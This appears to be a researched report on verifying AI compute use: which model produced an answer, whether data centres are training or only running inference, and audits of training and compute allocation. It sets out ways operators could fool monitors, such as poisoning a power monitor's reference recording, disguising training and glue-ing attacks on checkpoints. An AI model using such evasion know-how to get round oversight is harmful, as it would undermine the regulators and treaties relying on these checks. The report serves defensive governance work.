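The most direct check is to run the committed model again and see whether it gives the same answer:

1. The provider logs each prompt, answer and setting, and gives the verifier a fingerprint of the log so that it cannot change the entries later.
2. The verifier picks some entries at random. The provider must not know in advance which ones.
3. The verifier runs the committed model on those prompts, using hardware it trusts.
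4. The verifier compares its results with the log.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it. A model normally produces one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

The main drawback is that the verifier needs the weights. Anyone can check an open-weight model this way, but for a secret model the verifier would have to work on the developer's premises or inside an enclave. The verifier also sees the prompts it checks, which may contain private information. The provider could also leave some answers out of the log, so the verifier needs a way to test whether the log is complete, such as comparing it with copies customers have kept.

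### Why the same input can give different numbers

The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when nobody has tampered with anything, which makes the comparison harder. This happens because computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can affect the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

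A GPU splits each long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size), which changes constantly with demand. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result. That difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and all the text generated afterwards may then be different.

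Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a "temperature" of zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely token. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different answers.

A verifier that demanded identical text would therefore accuse honest providers. It can avoid part of the problem by feeding the provider's tokens into the model, so one early difference does not change the rest of the comparison. It must still either tolerate small differences or reproduce the provider's calculation exactly.

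### TOPLOC, DiFR and bit-exact verification

Three recent methods handle these differences in different ways.

| | TOPLOC (2025) | Token-DiFR (November 2025) | Bit-exact method (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider records | The 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, and their positions | The tokens and the random seed | Weights, chip type, software, division of work between chips, and batch sizes |
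| How the verifier compares | Differences must stay within a fixed limit | Average difference must be close to that of honest runs | Results must match exactly |
| What it detects | A model whose internal values are clearly different | Compression, wrong settings and some bugs | Any change that affects the numbers |
| Extra cost to the provider | Sending a few bytes per token | None | Storing one extra number per pass through the model |

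TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, relies on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. The provider sends a compact record of the largest activations, and the verifier recalculates them. Karvonen and colleagues, whose own method competes with TOPLOC, found that TOPLOC's single limit for all models was too loose to detect small changes such as quantisation. Their more basic objection, which does not depend on their measurements, is that matching activations show only that the model processed a text, which somebody else could have written.

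DiFR closes most of this gap by fixing the random choices in advance. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, and many systems then add a random number before picking the highest total:

total for a token = raw score + temperature × random number

The random numbers come from a short starting value called the seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched.

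When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.20 for "cat", 5.19 for "dog" and 2.20 for "fish". If the provider's answer contains "dog", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "fish", the gap is 3, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on approved hardware.

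With 300 tokens, this method rated a randomly chosen batch from a model quantised to 4 bits as more suspicious than one from the original model more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens because it compares compressed activations. It sends 25–75% less data than earlier methods that compare activations but, like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model generated the words.

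Token-DiFR works less well when honest providers use different equipment. When Karvonen and colleagues combined honest runs of one mixture-of-experts model on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, the normal variation was so wide that they had difficulty detecting a small increase in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. Their main tests covered compression, the wrong seed and the wrong temperature, so regulators would need further tests to know how well the method detects a model lightly retrained to remove its safeguards.

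Any tolerance also gives a dishonest provider some room to deviate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removes the tolerance by showing that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran models repeatedly with standard software and got identical numbers whenever the recorded conditions were the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also produced identical results. The exceptions came from a few pieces of software that let parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Among the large mixture-of-experts models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem.

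The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that were compared. This could matter to a country that distrusts Nvidia's hardware or cannot buy it. But the program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, and it covers only inference on Nvidia chips.

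Cankaya's result seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who write that exact reproduction is rarely possible in practice, but they are considering cases where providers use varied equipment and may not record all the details. Exact checking suits a regulator that can require standard logs, while statistical checking suits a customer who wants to test an unfamiliar provider today.

Those logs may need to contain more than Cankaya lists. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, in modes meant to give consistent results. Three of the four configurations matched every time for Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches for Gemma 3 4B. Neither vLLM configuration matched in any of 90 comparisons where the server had divided the prompt into different pieces. Reusing stored results from an earlier request also changed the numbers,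 and Cankaya's list does not explicitly cover this.

Qin and colleagues wrote an inference program, Vosti, with a formal proof that such choices cannot affect the results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It produced tokens faster than vLLM's consistent modes, but more slowly than the normal modes of both programs. Providers may therefore have to choose between keeping very detailed logs and giving up some speed.

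### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check an output without having the weights or running the model. The prover shows that applying the committed weights to the prompt, using the specified calculation, gives that output.

The idea depends on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a prover says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The verifier can choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

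A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

If C is wrong, a suitably random *r* will almost certainly expose the error. With tables of 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, but this test takes about 50 million. Practical proof systems use more elaborate versions of such tests, hide the weights, and generate the random challenges with a hash function so that the verifier does not have to send any.

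In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. 孙 (2026) gives the most detailed news account of its technical report, in Chinese, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*. The provider first commits to the model's weights, then answers requests as usual. Separate hardware later repeats the calculation and records every operation, including multiplications and rounding. FlashProve then generates a proof that every step followed the rules and used the committed weights.

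The developers tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve has to prove only the calculations that took place and the model's choice of experts, so the work grows with the 17 billion parameters used rather than all 400 billion.

| Measurement | Result for Llama 4 Maverick |
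|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs on one H100 | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, or 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 times in the main test, 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request |
| Checking a proof without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

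The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only one output token, the first after the prompt. Proving every token of a reply took no measurable extra time, but the rate falls to about 39 per second if only reply tokens are counted. The rate also depends on handling many requests together. A single request took 58 seconds, compared with about nine seconds per request in a group of 24.

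孙 reports that the developers compared FlashProve's overhead with the time the model takes to process a prompt, which is the fastest part of inference. The overhead would probably be smaller relative to the time the model takes to write a long reply.

Even so, FlashProve is a large advance on earlier systems. The proofs of test scores that South and colleagues produced in 2024 covered only a tiny language model. Karvonen and colleagues and 孙 give these figures for larger models:

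| System | Parameters | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| VerInf | 400 billion (Maverick) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion (Maverick) | 3.7 minutes for about 24,600 tokens |

Per token, FlashProve was more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf. Some of that difference comes from the hardware, since VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The two systems also did not prove exactly the same thing. The improvement for the verifier is just as important, since VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that VerInf had produced the only earlier proof for Maverick.

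FlashProve is still far from ready for ordinary use. It can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the reply. Cankaya cites a study of the model-routing service OpenRouter in which the average request had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply, together nearly six times FlashProve's limit. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced a rival system in August with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Attestable describes its speed measurements as early results.

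Another limit is that FlashProve's main test confirms that a token was the model's highest-scoring option, whereas chat services usually add some randomness to the selection. A proof for such a service would also have to cover the random numbers, perhaps using a seed fixed in advance as in DiFR. FlashProve also converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally use floating-point numbers. The two versions may sometimes produce different tokens, so an honest provider could fail to prove that its model produced an answer. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version.

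The verifier must also trust that the software is correct. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. They also wrote two programs that check FlashProve's proofs, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one tied closely to the Lean work, and the two agreed on every test. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

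FlashProve relies on hash functions rather than the signatures that chips use for attestation. Anthropic says this should protect it against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

CommitLLM, which the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems helped to develop, is one intermediate option. It is meant to be harder to fool than statistical checks and to require much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs an open-weight model on GPUs in the normal way, makes a cryptographic commitment to its work, and has to respond if someone audits it.

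### Why checking a few answers can be enough

Proving every answer at 95 times the normal GPU time would be absurdly expensive. But a provider that does not know which answers a verifier will check has to be able to prove all of them. If the verifier checks each answer with probability *q*, and the provider gives *F* false ones (answers that did not come from the committed model), then:

P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*F*

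If the verifier checks one answer in 100,000 and the provider gives 300,000 false answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The checks add 0.095% to the service's GPU time.

| Share of answers checked | Extra GPU time at 95 times normal | False answers needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,500% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
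| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 300,000 |

If FlashProve could handle the model behind a service as quickly as it handled Maverick in the main test, and the service gave a billion answers a day, proving every answer would take more than 100,000 H100s working around the clock. Proving one answer in 100,000 would take slightly more than one H100 and produce about 190 gigabytes of proofs a day. A leading model with longer answers would need more compute, but the amount could rise a lot before it became prohibitive.

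Suppose this provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. That would be ten million answers a day, and the verifier would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of those given in the first 43 minutes. The provider would save very little money in that time.

Sampling is much weaker against rare, targeted tampering. If an attacker altered only 300 answers, checking one in 100,000 would catch the attack about 0.3% of the time. A verifier could check sensitive uses more often, or let customers demand a proof for any answer that matters. Checking one in 100 of those answers would restore the 95% chance of detection, and would be practical if there were few of them.

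The same arithmetic applies to recomputation. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records were false, and that a verifier could imitate the necessary GPU calculations with tens to hundreds of ordinary processors. However, these checks cover 50 batches of 64 requests, so if the provider falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have only 50 independent checks and a 5% chance of detection. The verifier would do better to choose each of the 3,200 requests from a different batch. This should be possible, because in Cankaya's experiments the results depended on the number of other requests in a batch but not on their contents.

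All these calculations assume that the provider must produce valid evidence whenever the verifier asks. The verifier must therefore treat a missing log entry or proof as a failed check, after allowing for honest breakdowns. It must also investigate failures before accusing the provider, because a statistical method will sometimes flag honest answers.

Recomputation needs far less computing power than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier must have access to the weights. When the verifier checks only a small sample, computing power is no longer the main reason to prefer one method, and a zero-knowledge proof is the better choice if the developer will not allow that access. A verifier using FlashProve still needs the prompt and the answer, so FlashProve protects the developer's secrets better than the user's.

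### What the checks leave unproved

孙 notes that when a proof arrives after the answer, a user might receive a malicious reply before the check reveals it, and nobody can take back information that has leaked. Delayed checks can deter a provider that expects to be caught, but they are much less useful against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

The checks also cover only the answers the verifier knows about. A provider could prove which model produced each one and still use other chips to train a new model. Detecting that training requires evidence about the whole data centre.

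Even if the weights that produced an answer match those that were tested, the safeguards may differ. Filters, hidden instructions and access to tools can change what a user can do with a model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so a fingerprint of the weights might not distinguish them. To rely on an earlier safety test, a regulator would also need evidence about the rest of the system, such as commitments to the filters and instructions.

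Anthropic has suggested using proofs to show that a model tried to do something and failed. Before releasing a software update, a company might prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a security flaw without finding one. Such a proof would prevent the company from claiming a search it never ran or secretly using a weaker model. But a better prompt or a longer search might have found a flaw, just as stronger elicitation might change the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

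Proof that a particular model produced an answer also doesn't show that the answer is true or safe. If an approved model recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the proof for that answer will be as valid as the proof for a correct one.

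## Telling training from inference in a data centre

To check a claim such as "no training is under way here", a verifier has to find out what all the chips in a building are doing. Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. They differ in how the chips draw power, what data the chips send to one another and what the chips keep in memory. Researchers have built a method to check for each difference.

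### What differs physically

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. They process a batch of examples, exchange the resulting changes to the weights and apply them. Power use tends to rise and fall with this cycle. In inference, the load depends on customers' requests, each of which has two phases. Reading the prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while the speed of writing the answer depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory.

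Training and inference differ much more in their network traffic. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Inference on text needs very little of this. Google had the equivalent of roughly three million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If all those chips sat in racks of 100 and served customers, each rack would have handled about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes of text, a second.

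Training also uses more memory than inference. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that it needs room for the calculated changes to the weights, intermediate results and running averages that guide each update. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. A common training method keeps two running averages for every weight, which add another eight terabytes at four bytes each.

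Reinforcement learning blurs all three differences, because most of its computation goes into producing attempts at a task, which is inference.

### Listening to a chip's power supply

A sensor on a power cable can measure a chip's current without relying on the chip's own reports. One way to interpret the signal is to train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two earlier studies whose classifiers reached 97% and 98%. Detection fell to 43% in one study and 48–88% in the other when workloads used one type of disguise that the classifiers had not been trained on, although an additional test in that second study raised it to at least 98%.

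Kimpson tested a different approach, a signature check. The verifier records the work that the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different, so it does not have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, served a small language model, trained it openly or trained it under one of five disguises, such as alternating training with inference. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the signal's shape. A separate model, trained only on declared work, then scored how unusual each window was. In continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, and three unusual windows out of five set off an alarm.

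The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including the disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. These episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay before detection was three seconds.

The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served the model for only about 28 minutes. The monitor gave no false alarms while the chip was serving the model, but that period was too short to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

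#### Why the reference recording matters

The check compares new signals with a reference recording of permitted work. The verifier makes this recording on the operator's own chip, so an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make later training pass the check.

The reference consists of two sets of recordings: the model learns what declared work looks like from the first, and the second fixes the alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the second set scored above it. If training makes up 5% of that set, the threshold rises into the range of scores that training produces. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work cut the detection of one disguised run to zero. The monitor gave no extra alarms on declared work, so there was no visible sign of the problem.

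An honest omission from the reference can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time. But when idle time was missing only from the recordings the model learned from, the threshold rose and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier can test for silent failure by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. Undisguised training would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such windows. The monitor with the 18 added windows would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training even though it missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to resemble the training that a cheat would hide. Kimpson also recommends that verifiers witness the reference recording and spread it over several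 sessions, because a monitor based on a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

#### From one chip to a whole site

The experiment used a model with 168 million weights on one chip, while leading developers train models thousands of times larger on thousands of chips. It covered one model's declared work, but a company that serves many models would need a reference for every kind of work. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson did not include the one that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies.

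If 100,000 chips each gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms at once, as they should during a large training run. However, a software update might also set off many alarms at once, and testing one chip cannot show how often that would happen.

An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that anyone trained a model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Power sensing is therefore a promising way to decide when to ask questions, but an alarm is weak evidence of a violation.

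### Watching and limiting the traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. On an optical fibre, it can be a splitter that diverts some of the light and has no software for either side to tamper with.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

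1. All traffic in and out passes through the gateway, which rewrites the packet headers and adjusts the timing to remove places where someone could hide a message.
2. The gateway calculates a fingerprint of the data and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier. A splitter lets the operator see everything that the verifier receives.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some fingerprints at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the verifier.

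Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design assumes that inspectors watch the building, since an operator could otherwise run an extra cable. The design makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre but does not stop the work, so they are studying additional taps between the chips.

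#### What a bandwidth limit does

The verifier could also limit how fast racks may send data. The time a transfer takes is the amount of data divided by the speed. A full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is one terabyte.

| Limit per rack | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (existing fast cables) | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
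| 100 KB/s | 116 days |

Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step and needs thousands of steps. At 28 hours per exchange, 1,000 steps would take more than three years. For inference, the Google figures suggest that each rack would need 20 kilobytes of text a second, and a limit of 10 megabytes a second would allow about 500 times that. Video services would need more, and some providers would have to reorganise their systems because they use the fast cables to pass a model's working data between racks.

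These limits are less effective against training methods that need only infrequent communication. Separate groups of chips can each train a copy of the model for hours or days before combining their updates. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that this cuts communication at least a thousandfold, and that compressing the updates can cut it a further hundredfold. A one-terabyte update compressed a hundredfold would take about 17 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second, which would hardly delay groups that combined updates every four days. It is uncertain whether a leading model trained this way would be as good as one trained normally, because the methods may lose quality as the number of groups grows.

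Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. A developer could generate the model's attempts at tasks on monitored chips, where the work looks like inference, and update the weights on a smaller number of undeclared chips. New weights would have to enter the monitored site and the best attempts would have to leave it, but both can be small enough to fit within a loose limit on data transfer. The essay concludes that the prototypes available when it was written would barely slow training.

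It proposes three stronger measures, any one of which would probably slow training with today's methods:

- *Accounting for capacity.* The verifier works out how much computation or memory the declared requests need and compares this with what the servers have. Declared work should explain more than 95% of it.
- *Frequent wiping.* The operator erases the servers every few minutes, before a hidden model can finish loading.
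- *Stricter recomputation.* The verifier repeats a sample of outputs, and the tolerance for mismatches leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic unexplained.

The essay takes 1% as the mismatch that existing recomputation tolerates. Under a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, this would let out about one kilobyte of unexplained data every second. A 0.01% tolerance would cut this to ten bytes. Cankaya's bit-exact method needs no tolerance for most inference software, so the 1% figure is not a fixed property of AI systems. Lowering the tolerance therefore looks like the most achievable of the three measures.

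The essay originally estimated that any one of these measures would work for at least a year, because developers would need time to invent training methods that got around it. That estimate excludes a period in which AI itself greatly speeds up research. The essay's author later became more optimistic, and added that developers could probably build a subset of the measures at short notice.

### Wiping memory and proving it

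Training changes a model's weights gradually over days or weeks. If the operator has to erase every server regularly and reload only approved models, the erasures also remove any progress from hidden training on those servers.

The verifier needs proof that the operator erased everything. The usual method is to make the operator fill the memory with data that leaves no room for anything else. The verifier sends a short starting value, and the servers calculate a long series of numbers from it, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then requests the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the servers can respond in time only if they have stored the numbers.

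Amodo Design, the engineering company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, has tried this. Its *Memory Wipes* describes a small demonstration that erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and all of an attached drive. The engineers then measured the method's speed on server hardware with H200 chips.

The design allowed one millisecond for each reply. The server's processor could calculate about 40,900 values in that time, so the design used a series in which rebuilding a missing number took at least 65,536 calculations. This security made the memory slow to fill. In an early version, the processor had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it kept, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel was much faster.

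Amodo Design estimated from these measurements that wiping a server tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes excluding its disks and more than 24 hours including them. Wiping the disks takes so long because they cannot sustain their advertised speed. The test drive began at about 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Both estimates are extrapolations, and the company has not yet wiped a full rack.

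A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a tray's time, but one every two hours would take up 36%. Wiping every few minutes is out of the question at this speed. How often it is necessary depends on the bandwidth limit:

new data on a server ≤ bandwidth limit × time between wipes

At 100 kilobytes a second, a server could take in up to 8.6 gigabytes in a day but only 30 megabytes in five minutes. The essay on slowing training considers a hidden model of about three gigabytes, which would take more than eight hours to load at that rate. A daily wipe would therefore come too late to stop the model from loading. Wiping every two hours would leave little safety margin if developers could make such models smaller.

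Keeping the disks outside the trays would avoid the 24-hour wipe. Amodo Design plans to study this, along with partial wipes and writing to several disks at once. The company expects less than one gigabyte per system to remain unwiped, which is a tiny share, but a thousand such systems could together hold almost a terabyte. All the memory also has to be full at the same moment, because an operator could otherwise move data from a machine that has not yet been wiped to one that has. Network switches contain memory too, and the company has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

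### Limiting what goes into each output

Reuter and colleagues (2026) have the verifier ask how much data and computation went into each output that leaves the data centre, rather than whether a program counts as training.

The operator commits to a fixed package containing the model's weights and the code that runs them. It then divides the recorded traffic into pairs, each containing an input and the resulting output. Each pair must stay within limits on the size of the input, the size of the output and the amount of computation between them. The verifier checks a random sample of pairs by having a separate machine start from the fixed package, receive the input and reproduce the output. If the original calculation used anything else, such as weights that had changed since the commitment, the results will not match.

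Ordinary inference easily passes a test that each output must come from a small input, because a million tokens of text take up only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens uses a million times as much data, and all of it affects the final weights, so the operator cannot present those weights as the output of one small input.

The operator also cannot simply divide training into small steps, because each step starts from the weights and running averages left by the previous one. Those are not in the fixed package, so they would count as input. For a very large model they take up 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the million-token input. Compression would narrow this gap, but closing it would take several orders of magnitude more compression than the hundredfold estimated for ordinary updates.

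The verifier also does not need to read the operator's code or recognise training methods that nobody has invented yet. The operator can even own the machine that reproduces the outputs, as long as the verifier can confirm its inputs, outputs and computing power. This would keep trade secrets with the operator.

The proposal still depends on taps that capture all the traffic. It also requires a rule about new packages, because an operator who could commit to new weights every few hours could bring in the results of training done elsewhere. The limits also have to suit honest customers. An AI agent that works for days on a large collection of files needs much more input than a chatbot, but raising the limit leaves more room for training.

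### Checking training that the rules allow

An agreement may permit some training, for example below a compute threshold. The verifier then needs to know what the operator trained, with what data and for how long, which is harder than confirming that no training took place.

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the snapshots saved by the chips link the developer's training record to work the chips did. That record includes the data, the code, the settings and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. Inspectors choose a segment between two checkpoints, repeat the training from the first and see whether they arrive at the second. They can also use the segments to determine how much computation the run used.

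Baker and colleagues point to two related techniques. In *proof-of-learning*, the developer saves checkpoints and the order of the training examples so that a verifier can repeat selected steps. *Proof-of-training-data* is meant to show which examples the developer used and that none are missing from the record. One of its tests relies on the fact that models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just learned from.

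Sampling is less effective for training than for inference because a false segment of training can affect everything after it, while a false answer affects one customer. Baker and colleagues note the possibility of "glue-ing" attacks, in which a false segment joins stretches of genuine training. If one of a run's 1,000 segments is false, repeating 30 at random gives a 3% chance of finding it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating those 30 segments would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters of what DeepSeek-R1 used in total. Inspectors can improve their chances by choosing segments in which the weights changed unusually, but they still have to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide small changes within that allowance.

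#### AFTUNE's recorded blocks

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, a working system for cases where a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer fingerprints of those numbers. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave on the company's premises repeats them and compares the results. The enclave doesn't have to hold the whole model, and the customer never sees the weights.

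Jin and colleagues measured the cost on several open models. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights:

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to repeat one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

The extra time is bearable, but the storage grows quickly. Even with the largest blocks, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. Large blocks also let rounding errors build up, so the verifier has to tolerate bigger differences.

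If a company altered 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checked ten, the customer would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered block. If the company altered only one block, the chance would be 1%. Jin and colleagues advise choosing the blocks only after training has ended, because a company that watches early checks could learn which blocks the customer tends to check. Customers can also focus on the blocks most relevant to a particular threat, such as those where the training data enters the model.

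AFTUNE depends on the enclave's security and addresses a narrower problem than a treaty would. The customer supplies the data and settings and wants to know whether the company used them. A treaty inspector would also have to find out whether the declared data and purpose were permitted, and whether other chips were being used for something else. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, not training a leading model from scratch.

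### The dispute over inference-only verification

The AI Futures Project proposes building inference-only verification first and adding verified training later. Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips run approved models and do no training. This is simpler than verifying training because the weights stay fixed and each output depends on a small input. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), whose author writes as a non-expert, gives a practical reason to want such tools soon. They are not ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. With working tools, the data centres could be switched back on to serve customers.

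A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* also favours starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Another participant doubts that exact replay could cover every training run.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui thinks that verifying training is arguably more demanding, but that it would allow some training to continue under agreed restrictions. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or propose putting all effort into verifying training instead.

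Some sceptics doubt that governments need technical methods to verify that chips run only inference. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the United States and China put chips that run only a fixed model in a shared data centre in Greenland, and an American and a Chinese technician set up each chip together. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors inside AI companies, with access to the buildings, code, work logs and internal messages. These arrangements need less new technology, but a shared data centre covers only the chips inside it, and inspectors with that much access would learn many of the secrets that the technical methods are meant to protect.

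The best order depends on what governments are likely to agree to. They need inference-only verification if they halt training altogether, but if they permit smaller runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, they will need a way to check training from the first day. Lui's caution is reasonable because nobody knows which kind of agreement is more likely, and reinforcement learning makes "inference only" a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

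Much of the equipment would serve either purpose. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that records traffic with network taps, commits to the records and checks random samples. This system could be used to verify many different rules. Memory wipes and very tight bandwidth limits, however, would obstruct permitted training as well as prohibited training. Funders who are unsure which rules an agreement will contain therefore have good reason to pay for taps and exact recomputation first.

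## Auditing how a company divides its compute

Power sensors and network taps can help show whether chips are training a model, but they reveal little about the purpose of the work. An experiment could make a model more capable, safer or both. A government that wanted to slow AI development without halting it would need to know how much of a company's compute goes into building more capable models.

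In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which a company would regularly report how it divides its compute and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland (2026) made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and a week later Dean and Larsen (2026) gave a detailed method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

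Outsiders can already estimate some companies' total compute. For example, OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI infers that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. That figure doesn't show how much of the compute is used for research.

### From job records to a public report

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. Research entries also point to the code and data. Customer entries give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the work feeds into training. The log links each research job to the AI agent that started it and to any agents the job starts. An auditor needs these links because an agent may use little compute itself but launch experiments that use a great deal.

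The company then adds up the chip-hours and uses both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into categories. It also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, chips that are out of service and new equipment not yet in use.

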